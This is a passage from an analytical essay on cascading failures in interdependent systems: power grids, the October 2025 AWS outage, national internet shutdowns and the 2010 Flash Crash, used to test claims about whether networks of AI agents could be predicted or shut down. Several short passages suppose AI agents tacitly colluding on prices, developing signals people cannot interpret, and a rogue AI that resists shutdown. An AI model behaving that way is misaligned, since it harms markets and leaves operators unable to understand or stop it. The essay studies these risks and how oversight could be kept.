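| 10 | 46% | 27% |
| 14 | 46% | 11% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

From stage 5 to stage 10, the second cascade removes less than two percentage points per stage, so someone watching it then could easily conclude that the worst was over.

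Like the delay in Huberman and Hogg's model, the damage here has a measurable threshold, which is exact for a very large network. In a smaller one, the outcome near the threshold depends on chance, and Buldyrev and colleagues found that the width of this uncertain range is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of nodes. If each node fails independently, the range extends roughly five percentage points either side of the threshold for a hundred nodes, and half a point for ten thousand.

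In the model, more links within each network make the pair less fragile. With eight links per node instead of four, the pair survives until 69 per cent of the nodes are lost. The model also gives no evidence that more links make a network harder to predict. The fragility comes from dependence between the networks. Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, are known to help a single network survive random failures, but they make a linked pair more vulnerable because a hub may depend on a partner with hardly any links and fail when that partner is cut off.

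### Whether real grids behave this way

In the basic model, every node has exactly one partner and fails as soon as that partner does, but real equipment often has batteries or a second supplier. *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) cites a 2010 finding by Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin that weaker coupling makes the collapse gradual instead of abrupt. If random damage strikes both networks equally and only a share q of the nodes have partners, the collapse becomes gradual when q falls below (k + 1 − √(2k + 1))/k, where k is the number of links per node. With four links per node, this threshold is one half.

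Links between networks can also make large blackouts less likely. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) treats a neighbouring grid as a reservoir for extra load. In one of its calculations, adding some connections between two networks cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70 per cent. Adding too many was harmful, because each network then also received the other's overloads.

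The physics of electricity makes a larger difference. In Buldyrev's model, a node fails when it loses its partner or its connection. In a grid, the current from a failed line moves to parallel lines, so the next failure may be hundreds of miles away. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), Korkali, Veneman and colleagues simulated these flows on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes. They linked it to a communication network, knocked out 5 per cent of the nodes at random, and varied the share of nodes that were linked to the other network.

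In two of the three versions of the model by Korkali and colleagues, more links between the grid and its communication network always made the grid more robust, because the control centre could detect overloaded lines and cut generation or demand before the lines failed. This held even when a local power loss could disable the communication equipment there. More links were harmful only in the third version, in which generators and customers went down as soon as their communication node did. Korkali and colleagues consider that version unrealistic because engineers install backup power to prevent such failures.

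The Italian blackout fits the model poorly. In UCTE's account, the grid collapsed without any failure of the communication network, although a poor telephone call contributed. Telecommunications trouble came about three hours later and complicated the restart, when GRTN's control room in Rome lost its data from the Florence area and northern Rome, and then from Naples and Palermo. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) gives the interdependence of power and communications a "decisive role" in the blackout, but the official sequence of events does not support this.

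The third version may be less far-fetched for a network of AI agents than for a grid. An agent that cannot work without another's output stops when that output stops, unless its builders have given it a substitute. The simulations are a reason to check whether each link between agents mainly passes on failures or mainly helps somebody contain them.

### Data centres that disconnected together

On 10 July 2024, the grid in northern Virginia lost about 1,500 MW of demand in little more than a minute. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centres were involved. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, published its findings in January 2025.

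According to NERC's *Incident Review*, a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment tried three times from each end to reconnect the line, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. The grid's protection cleared every fault correctly, the longest in 66 milliseconds. But each fault briefly lowered the voltage, and many data centres used a scheme that counts such dips. Typically, if the scheme detects three within a minute, it switches the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and at that moment about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid. It stayed disconnected for hours.

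The sites behaved alike because they had similar rules and received the same signal, not because they depended on one another. A test of one data centre would have shown its protection working as its owner intended. Seeing the danger required adding up the sites that would respond in the same way. The grid's operators had not anticipated a loss of this kind, though they could have done so with information that the data centres' owners and suppliers already had. NERC therefore advised operators to require models of how large customers respond to disturbances.

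A similar loss followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that a mechanical failure took a line out of service and data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two. Unlike the 2024 loss, this was a cascade in the strict sense, because the first disconnection caused the second. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) gives the likely cause as poor ride-through, meaning equipment's limited ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance.

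Binding rules have come slowly. In its 2025 review, NERC did not settle whether large consumers should have to register with it. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads by 31 December. PJM said in August that this first set would not include minimum ride-through requirements, which it expected in 2027. Until then, no NERC standard requires a data centre to stay connected through a fault that the grid has handled correctly.

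### A scenario with AI agents

AI agents played no part in any of these events. Darius and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, imagine a grid that uses them. Agents in each home would run the heating, the washing machine and the solar panels. Other agents would pool the capacity of many homes and sell it on the electricity market, and others would forecast demand and relieve congested lines. The scenario draws on existing research, but nobody has run such a grid, so it identifies possible failures without estimating how likely they are.

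In one part of the scenario, trading agents read an optimistic forecast and buy. Others see the price rise and buy too, and news of the rise brings in more buyers. In another part, pricing agents learn to raise prices together without any agreement. Prices could become chaotic when some agents follow the trend, some bet against it and some send misleading signals.

AI agents that must cooperate with limited information may develop their own signals, which are efficient but which people cannot understand. An attack or an unfamiliar situation could then disrupt their cooperation, and operators would struggle to find the cause. This would remove the advantage that Korkali and colleagues found in coupling, at least if operators in the control centre could no longer interpret the data they received.

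Chaotic prices could black out a country only if they changed physical supply or demand faster than reserves and automatic protection could respond. This might happen if a million home batteries reacted to the same price and all switched at once, as the data centres in Virginia did. Darius and colleagues note that grid operation still relies mainly on human operators in control centres. As long as that remains true, people could switch off the agents and keep the grid running.

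### Switching a grid off and on again

Grid operators deliberately disconnect some customers to keep supply and demand in balance for the rest, a practice called load shedding. Italy's automatic plan in 2003 disconnected the reservoir pumps first, when the frequency fell to 49.7 hertz. From 48.8 hertz downwards, it cut off customers in about 14 steps, each covering 3 to 5 per cent of an area's load. The plan covered 50 to 60 per cent of national demand. GRTN's control room could also disconnect about 1,200 MW of industrial load by hand within a minute or two.

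A grid has many switches, and engineers decide in advance which will act and when, so nobody has to seek permission during the emergency. But the harm done by cutting off power limits how much the plan can disconnect. According to UCTE, contracts and laws exempted certain customers, who made up most of the residential load at night. The plan therefore had less to disconnect at 3:30 a.m. than it would have had by day.

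Stopping the whole grid is also possible. Italy's grid stopped within minutes although nobody intended it, and operators could presumably stop one on purpose by opening enough circuits. They are deterred by the harm this would cause, much of which would come from having to restart the grid.

Most large power stations need electricity to start, since their pumps and other equipment run on it. A station can avoid this problem if it keeps running when the grid fails and supplies only itself, as eight of the 31 thermal units that tried this in Italy did. Otherwise operators must begin with a black start, using hydroelectric plants or gas turbines that can start without outside power. They send current along a prepared route to a larger station, add customers a few at a time to keep the frequency steady, and finally join the separate areas once their currents are in step.

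Italy's plan had 26 such routes. Some of the black-start units failed, and crews had to drive to substations where remote control did not work. The reservoirs were low because the blackout had interrupted the night's pumping. Half the load was back after six and a half hours and 99 per cent after 15 hours. The last customers had power again after 18 hours and 12 minutes.

The restart would have taken longer without help from abroad. The first line to Switzerland was working again 18 minutes after the collapse, and the north, which could draw power from its neighbours, recovered first. Sicily tried several times to restart on its own but failed, and had to wait until the mainland could supply it late in the afternoon. Software is easier to restart than a power station, because a stored copy of an agent does not need a running one to start it. But if each agent in a network needs another's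 output before it can work, the people restarting them would need help from outside the network, as Sicily did, and a network that spanned the world would have no outside source of help.

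## The internet: the cloud failure of October 2025 and deliberate shutdowns

The internet is Takahashi's other example of a system that people cannot switch off. In October 2025 a fault in one company's software stopped many of the services that businesses rent over the internet. Governments also regularly and deliberately cut off internet access in regions or whole countries. The accident is mostly relevant to the claim about prediction, and the deliberate cuts are relevant to the claim about shutdown.

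### How two programs emptied an address record

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing services such as servers and databases. Several of these services rely on one of its databases, DynamoDB. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region could no longer find that database. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains why.

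To use DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for services like DynamoDB. These records change constantly as machines fail and new ones start, so software maintains them. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a plan of which machines should receive requests, and another, the Enactor, updates the records to match the newest plan. Three copies of the Enactor run independently at separate sites so the others can continue if one fails.

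Before it applies a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. It then works through the list of addresses, which normally takes little time, and afterwards deletes any plans that are much older than its own. On 19 October two Enactors got in each other's way (the plan numbers here are only illustrative):

1. Enactor A checks that plan 10 is newer than the plan in use and begins to apply it, but unusual delays hold it up.
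2. The Planner keeps producing plans. Enactor B takes plan 50 and quickly applies it to every address.
3. Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main address and overwrites plan 50 with plan 10, because its check is now out of date.
4. Enactor B, clearing up, deletes plan 10 because it is so old. The main address now has no machines behind it.

Deleting a plan that was in use had left the system in a state that blocked all further updates, so no Enactor could repair the empty record and engineers had to correct it by hand.

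The Enactors count as very simple agents, and AWS mentions no AI in them. Each followed its rules, and testing one alone would have found nothing wrong. Testing two together would probably also have missed the fault, because it appears only when their steps happen in an unlucky order. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such programs in about 5.6 trillion.

That growth gives some support to Takahashi's idea that complexity prevents prediction. But engineers do not have to test every order if they can find a rule that keeps the system safe in any order. If the Enactor had checked a plan's age as part of every write, or if the clean-up had been blocked from deleting a plan in use, the record would not have ended up empty. Nobody foresaw this failure, but someone could have by asking what would happen if the check went stale.

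### Why the repair took until the next afternoon

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The database's main address becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers trace the fault to the address record |
| 2:25 a.m. | They restore the record, but new servers still fail to start |
| 4:14 a.m. | They limit incoming work and begin restarting the programs that manage servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | New servers start again, but many requests still fail |
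| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of load balancers |
| 1:50 p.m. | Server launches are back to normal |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

Engineers needed 2 hours and 37 minutes to find and repair the original fault, and almost 12 more hours to deal with its effects. By the time the database was working again, the fault had spread to systems that did not recover on their own.

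The first of these was EC2, which rents out servers. Its management software holds a temporary lease on each physical machine and uses DynamoDB to confirm it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Customers' existing servers kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

At 2:25 a.m. the management software began to renew the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added more work to the queues. AWS had no established procedure for this state, which it calls "congestive collapse". Engineers tried several measures before they limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which emptied the queues.

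New servers could then start, but a backlog delayed the network settings they needed. This disrupted the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. A checking program tested new servers before their settings had arrived, marked them as faulty and removed them, then put them back when they passed the next test. This switching overloaded the checking program. Its slow responses triggered an automatic safeguard that took more capacity out of service, much of it healthy. Engineers stopped the cycle by turning the safeguard off.

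The lease system collapsed because the queue grew too long for renewal attempts to finish in time. AWS does not say what queue length is too long, but engineers can look for that threshold by testing the whole recovery process under load. AWS said it would add such tests.

Customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, waited longest. Its software tried to replace servers whose login credentials had expired but could not start the replacements. AWS finished restoring the affected systems at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the failure began.

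AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the defect. Customers everywhere depended on the database whose addresses these programs maintained, but the database could keep running without them. AWS alone controlled every copy of the programs and had undisputed authority to stop them. It could presumably manage without them because an address record remains usable for a while without updates, and staff can change it by other means. An automated system that makes decisions every second would be harder to do without.

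### Relying on one provider

The failure affected most services in AWS's most popular region, according to InfoQ (2025), a trade publication. AWS acknowledges that it hurt many customers but gives no number. It reports that some customers could not sign in to manage their systems. The failure also affected people who relied on AWS indirectly. Those who called businesses that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones, error messages or silence.

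For almost three hours, customers also could not open support cases. The support site had switched to another region as planned, but a program holding account data returned wrong data, and the site locked out legitimate customers. The site's designers had prepared for the possibility that the program might not respond. A backup designed to handle missing responses may still fail when a response is wrong, which matters for agents that act on each other's output.

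Servers already running in Northern Virginia kept running. Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use them, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the internet itself failed, and the networks connecting providers with their customers kept carrying traffic.

The businesses that stopped had therefore relied on one provider, and often on one of its regions. They can reduce this dependence by keeping copies of their systems in another region or with another company. Engineers debated both options after the failure, according to InfoQ. But copies cost money and may share a hidden weakness. During the failure, for example, Redshift customers in every AWS region could not run queries with one type of login for about an hour and a half, because a defect made the software look up user groups in Northern Virginia.

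Core AWS services in the same part of the United States had failed before. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a failure of the same database in September 2015, which also spread to other services. In February 2017 an employee entered a command incorrectly and removed too many servers from a storage system, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017). After these events, customers could reasonably expect a core service in the region to fail again some day and disrupt others. They could not predict the date or the defect from this history, but they had enough reason to arrange a backup.

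### Governments that switch the internet off

The digital-rights organisation Access Now publishes a yearly count of internet shutdowns. Its report *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) lists at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. The count includes blocks on single platforms, such as Albania's one-year ban on TikTok, and cuts in one province or town. A smaller number were complete national blackouts.

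Uganda's shutdown in January 2026 shows that a government may not need a central switch to cut off internet access if network operators obey its orders. Two days before a presidential election, the communications regulator instructed mobile operators to suspend public internet access at six in the evening. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) reports that traffic at the country's internet exchange, where local networks meet, fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1. Partial access returned after four days and full access on 26 January.

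Iran, a country of about 90 million people, went much further. It cut off the internet on 8 January 2026 during nationwide protests, and traffic did not recover substantially until 27 January. A longer cut after the American and Israeli attacks of 28 February lasted 88 days, according to DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026), and the monitoring group NetBlocks considers it the longest national shutdown on record. SBS (2026) reports that connections to the global internet stood at roughly 1 per cent of their pre-war level for most of that time.

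Iran's communications minister put the direct loss at $35.7 million a day. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, cites that figure along with independent estimates of $70–80 million a day including indirect damage. Over 88 days, the minister's figure comes to about $3.1 billion and the independent estimates to about $6–7 billion. According to ThePrint, NetBlocks had estimated losses of more than $2.6 billion after about 70 days.

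These figures are rough. Ynetnews and others quote up to $40 million a day, and ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) shows one way to get that number, by multiplying Iran's daily economic output of $1,016 million by the digital economy's 4 per cent share. This method counts all digital business as lost, though some could continue on networks inside Iran. It also leaves out losses in other businesses that sell or advertise online. The owner of a Tehran clothing company with more than 50 employees told ThePrint that the "digital siege, not the bombs" was the main cause of the country's job cuts and recession.

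### Staying connected

Iran's government reduced the harm to the activities it valued most. A slow domestic network still offered basic services, state-controlled news and messaging. The National Security Council also approved "Internet Pro", paid internet access for selected groups such as vetted merchants, technology companies and members of the Chamber of Commerce.

Everyone else had few options. Iranians had long got round censorship with virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through a server abroad. By early June, VPNs either cost too much or no longer worked well, according to ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026). Some people could telephone abroad by landline after entering a code, but they suspected that the authorities were listening. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that phone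 lines also went dead at times.

Satellite services such as Starlink can bypass local operators, but governments have found ways to restrict them too. Iran made unauthorised use a crime after its war with Israel in June 2025, and jammed signals in January 2026. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 shutdowns of satellite internet worldwide in 2025, up from four in 2024. The methods included confiscating equipment and suddenly demanding permit fees.

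Iran's president ordered access restored on 25 May. Several bodies share control of the country's internet, and before the order a team under the vice-president had been trying to reduce their overlapping responsibilities. This division of control may have made the shutdown harder to end, though it had not prevented it. On 5 June, ACLED described access as still only partly restored, although the government claimed otherwise.

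Takahashi's premise that people cannot shut down the internet because they depend on it is therefore false for a single country. Dependence makes a shutdown harmful, but the people who order it may not be the ones harmed. They may also care more about something else, such as controlling information during protests and war, as in Iran. Sometimes the harm does reach them. Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025, and mass protests followed. The government lifted the ban after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards, although anger over corruption and the police killings of protesters also contributed.

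### From one country to the world

Mozilla's *Growing darkness* (2026) points out that the global internet consists of local networks that depend on each other. The rest of the internet kept working while Iran was offline. Cutting the internet worldwide to stop a rogue AI would require operators in nearly every country to disconnect their networks, and no government or company has the authority to order that. It would also cost far more than Iran's shutdown.

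Some countries can lose their internet connection because of events elsewhere. On 23 October 2025, a problem at a submarine cable's landing station in Cameroon disrupted the internet there. It also affected the Central African Republic for 15 hours, because that country depends on cables through Cameroon. Rosson and Anthonio suspect tampering. They count 18 shutdowns that year imposed from outside the affected country. A small number of governments could therefore disconnect more than their own territories, but still far from the whole world.

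In 2025 Thai authorities twice ordered cuts to internet, telephone and electricity services for an area of Myanmar where online scam centres operated, with mixed results. The centres had prepared for a cut and avoided much of the effect by switching to Starlink and their own generators. Residents bore the effect of the cuts, and the centres sold them electricity at a high price.

Cutting connections also leaves computers running. Iran's domestic network worked throughout the blackout, and agents on it could have continued to exchange messages. A cut would disrupt a network of agents more if they depended on one another. An agent in Tehran that needed the output of another in Frankfurt would have stopped working, while one that only competed with agents abroad could have carried on. Interdependence therefore makes agents easier to stop by cutting the links between them, but it also increases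 the harm of stopping them if people rely on them.

### A fictional cascade among AI agents

A month after the AWS failure, the journalist Gideon Lichfield imagined a worse one, a "Great Agentic Cascade" in July 2028, in his essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025). The essay discusses a book on AI and democracy by the security expert Bruce Schneier, who republished the essay on his website.

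In the story, hundreds of people die after a minor bug disables a company that manages traffic for many large internet services. The services' AI agents automatically rent servers from other cloud companies. Agents at those companies mistake the rush for a cyberattack, so they turn away new customers and slow service for existing ones. Businesses that own servers switch to them, and the extra demand for electricity leads agents at power companies to impose rolling blackouts. Driverless cars that depend on the cloud pull over and block ambulances. Investors' agents trade on the turmoil until the authorities close all markets.

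The beginning closely follows the AWS failure, in which a hidden defect in traffic-directing software also disabled services that depended on it. The misjudgement by the cloud companies' agents also has a parallel in that failure, when AWS's checking program mistook healthy machines for faulty ones and removed capacity that customers needed, and its support site shut out legitimate customers. But those errors occurred inside one company. Whether a failure at one cloud company would make its rivals turn customers away depends on the rivals' spare capacity and defences against attack, and the events of October 2025 give no evidence about either.

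The step from computing to electricity is the least convincing. Moving work from a cloud company to a customer's own servers changes where the electricity is used, which could overload a local line, but it need not raise total demand by much. In the known grid disturbances in Virginia, data centres suddenly used less power, not more. The blocked ambulances and the trading frenzy also have no counterpart in the AWS failure, although Lichfield likens the cascade to a stock-market "flash crash", and flash crashes have happened.

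Lichfield warns that agents, "each doing exactly what it's meant to", could together cause a disaster that nobody could predict. The case of the two Enactors supports the first part of this warning, but not the claim that nobody could have predicted the result. Lichfield describes such agents as inadvertently colluding, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), the report he draws on, distinguishes collusion from conflict and miscoordination. The Enactors fit miscoordination best, since they had the same goal but interfered with each other's work.

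Lichfield thought governments had hardly begun to discuss these risks in public. The Australian government has since funded a study of them by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) at the Gradient Institute, but the study does not commit the government to any action. Lichfield proposes that developers test how different models interact and publish the results. He also suggests a universal identity system for agents, like the numerical addresses of computers. If this system let cloud companies distinguish their customers' agents from attackers, it might have interrupted the cascade in his fictional scenario. It would not have helped AWS, because both Enactors belonged to the same company and had permission to change the record.

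## Financial markets: the Flash Crash of 2010 and the pause that ended it

Lichfield compared his fictional cascade to a "flash crash". A real one happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The Dow Jones average of 30 large companies dropped nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). Programs that decide for themselves when to buy and sell did much of the trading. They count as agents, though mostly simple ones.

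### Thirteen minutes

Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon's events from trading records and interviews. Their staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces the fall to the market for the E-mini, a contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index. Investors can use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's (CME) electronic platform.

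Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the value of standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later a mutual-fund company, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts using a mix of manual trading and programs that also considered price and time.

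High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts. Their programs trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold a large position for long. The firms had accumulated about 3,300 contracts when they began to sell, and they cut their holdings by about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. During those three minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, many of them with one another. The selling program responded to this extra volume by selling faster, although few new investors were buying.

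A rough calculation shows how such a rule can make its own selling accelerate. If each contract the program sells leads to m trades within a minute, counting the original sale, the program will sell another 0.09m contracts in the next minute as a result. This effect fades if m is less than about 11, but above that the program's own sales are enough to make it sell more every minute.

| Eastern time | Event |
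|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program begins to sell 75,000 contracts |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | It falls by another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | CME's computers pause trading in the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| about 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| about 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |
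| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier level |

The market absorbed the order for nine minutes, then fell about 5 per cent, with almost all of the fall coming in the next four and a half minutes. In the last 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The CFTC and SEC compare this to a game of hot potato. By then buyers' standing orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

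### One pause that helped and many that did harm

The pause came from a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts part of a system when a measured value passes a limit. CME's version is triggered by chains of "stop orders", which are instructions to sell once the price has fallen to a certain level. Such a chain can push the price down a long way when there are few buyers. If it would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about 0.6 per cent, trading stops for five seconds, though traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning.

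CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery. Its best evidence is a comparison with share prices, which had fallen almost in step with the E-mini. According to its testimony, the E-mini stopped falling when the pause began, while shares kept falling steeply. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and one event is not enough to establish what the price would have done without it. But when the pause began, the selling program still had about 40,000 contracts left, more than it had already sold, and it sold them while the price was rising. The size of the order alone therefore cannot explain the fall.

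Firms that traded individual shares had their own circuit breakers, and these made the crash worse. At about 2:45 p.m. the sudden fall tripped them at many firms at once. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, how much the firm had lost, and whether the exchanges might later cancel some trades. So many prices had fallen together that some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms resumed trading at less generous prices, and a significant number left the market altogether.

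Sell orders kept arriving, and for some shares the only bids left were "stub quotes", placeholder orders at absurd prices that firms posted because the rules required them to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. That evening the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. But more than 98 per cent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price.

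CME's pause stopped buying and selling together, which gave new buyers time to arrive, whereas a firm that paused on its own removed a potential buyer while the selling went on. Like the voltage protection at the data centres in Virginia, each firm's safeguard worked as its owner intended, and the harm came from so many acting at once.

### Four explanations and one set of records

The CFTC and SEC reported that the crash began when a large automated order that ignored price was placed in a market already under stress, and that other trading programs then made it worse. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, summed up their report by saying that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

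Part of the official account rests on early work by the economist Andrei Kirilenko and three colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade with the account numbers on both sides. In their 2014 draft, they wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it" (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*). They were more careful in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017, where they drew no conclusion about cause from the way traders' holdings moved with prices, because each influences the other.

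More than 15,000 accounts were sorted by trading pattern, and the 16 busiest middlemen were labelled high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower middlemen, the market makers, never held more than about 1,500. In the minutes when prices fell, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. The two groups of middlemen together could have taken on less than a fifth of that.

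The 16 accounts also tended to trade just ahead of price changes. On the three days before the crash, they normally placed about 34 per cent of the sell orders that traded immediately against a waiting buyer. Their share rose to 55 per cent just before a price fall and dropped to 15 per cent just after it. They behaved in much the same way on 6 May. The link between their holdings and prices did not change significantly during the fall, but the market makers' behaviour changed.

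This matters for single-agent tests because someone who had studied the high-frequency accounts on 5 May could have predicted their conduct on 6 May quite accurately and still had no warning of a crash. The difference on 6 May was in the flow of orders these accounts met and in how few other traders were willing to buy.

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen look for the cause in the links between markets. Normally, when a large seller pushes down the price of the E-mini, other traders buy it and sell the same shares elsewhere, for example through SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500. This trade, called arbitrage, connects the seller to buyers in other markets. If it stops, the seller "only meets local buyers" (Menkveld 2017), and the price has to fall much further to attract them.

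Just before the crash, prices for the same stock stopped matching across exchanges, and the stocks whose prices diverged first also crashed first. At one point sellers offered the E-mini for over 1 per cent less than buyers were bidding for SPY, according to INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of Yueshen's business school. Buying the E-mini and selling SPY would have made an easy profit, so the gap suggests that few traders could or dared to do it. The two economists estimate that the crash cost the mutual-fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6 per cent of its order's value. However, they call their evidence only "suggestive" in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*.

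The official report does not fit this explanation well, because arbitrage firms told the regulators that they were buying E-minis and selling SPY or shares during the worst minutes. Perhaps they were, but were too few or too slow to close the gap.

Another study, *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, puts more weight on the order itself. It measures time by the pace of business in each market instead of by the clock. By that measure, seemingly modest sales in five crashes, including those of 1929, 1987 and 2010, were exceptionally large and could have caused the price falls. In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of helping to cause the 2010 crash with large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Whether his orders mattered is also disputed.

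These detailed records did not settle the matter, because they show who traded with whom but not what would have happened if the company had sold more slowly or the fast traders had stayed out, and nobody can rerun the afternoon to find out. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used also leave out orders that never led to a trade. After they published their first results, the CFTC cut off academics' access to the data, so they could not directly estimate how much the fast traders' conduct cost the market makers.

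The explanations are partly compatible, since a large order could have started the fall, fast trading could have sped it up, and broken arbitrage could have kept buyers away. But they point to different remedies. Limiting carelessly designed selling programs would do little if the main weakness was in the links between exchanges.

Some of the risks were predictable, even though there is no agreement on what caused the crash. An engineer could have warned that a program guided only by volume might treat frantic trading as a sign of healthy demand. The program's information was also up to a minute old, and Huberman and Hogg's model shows that delayed information can cause instability by itself. Flash crashes have happened again since 2010, for instance in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House. It is reasonable to expect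 more, but nobody knows how to predict which day they will happen.

### Crashes too fast for people

Much smaller crashes are far more common. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues searched American share-price data from January 2006 to February 2011. They defined a crash as a price falling at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the same movement upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 14 per trading day across the market.

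Johnson and colleagues then found that the statistical pattern of event sizes changed abruptly for crashes shorter than about 0.65 seconds and spikes shorter than about 0.95 seconds. A chess grandmaster needs roughly 0.65 seconds just to notice that the king is in danger, so people can hardly intervene in anything faster. The researchers infer that at about this speed trading shifts from a mixture of people and machines to an "ecology" of machines alone. In their model, programs have only a few strategies at such speeds, so many use the same one and push the price the same way.

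The data are consistent with that model but do not establish it, because they record prices, not who traded. Although a person cannot react within half a second, one person can start a fall that lasts half a second by sending a large order that uses up all the nearby bids. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, attribute most such events to a type of order that sweeps through several exchanges at once. On their account, trading rules and the division of the market among many exchanges matter more than any crowd of similar programs. The counting rule also affects the result, because ten one-cent falls are enough to make a crash in a $12 share, while a $100 share must lose more than 80 cents.

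Even if every event began with a single order, people could not have stopped it in time, so safeguards for a market moving at that speed have to be automatic.

### More than a thousand halts in one day

After the Flash Crash, the SEC introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. By 2015 the rules set a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reached the edge of the band and stayed there for 15 seconds, trading in that share stopped for at least five minutes.

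On 24 August 2015, after Chinese share prices fell sharply, the Dow lost more than 1,000 points within minutes of opening. The SEC's research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* counts 1,278 trading halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products. Most involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and are themselves traded on an exchange.

A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They need current prices for both and must be able to trade both. When many of the shares stop trading, nobody knows exactly what the fund is worth. When the fund itself stops trading, an arbitrageur who has already sold the shares cannot complete the trade. Many arbitrageurs therefore withdrew, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held, which set off more halts.

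Halts could also delay the recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $95 a share, but it reopens at $70 with a 10 per cent price band. It cannot trade above $77 at first, so buyers who try to push the price back towards $95 may trigger another halt.

Arbitrage makes these markets interdependent, since traders in the fund cannot do their work without prices from the share market. Halting trading in even one share deprives everyone else of a price they need. The 2010 pause was simpler, because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange and stopped for only five seconds. The rules for reopening shares after a halt later changed in response to the problem of 2015.

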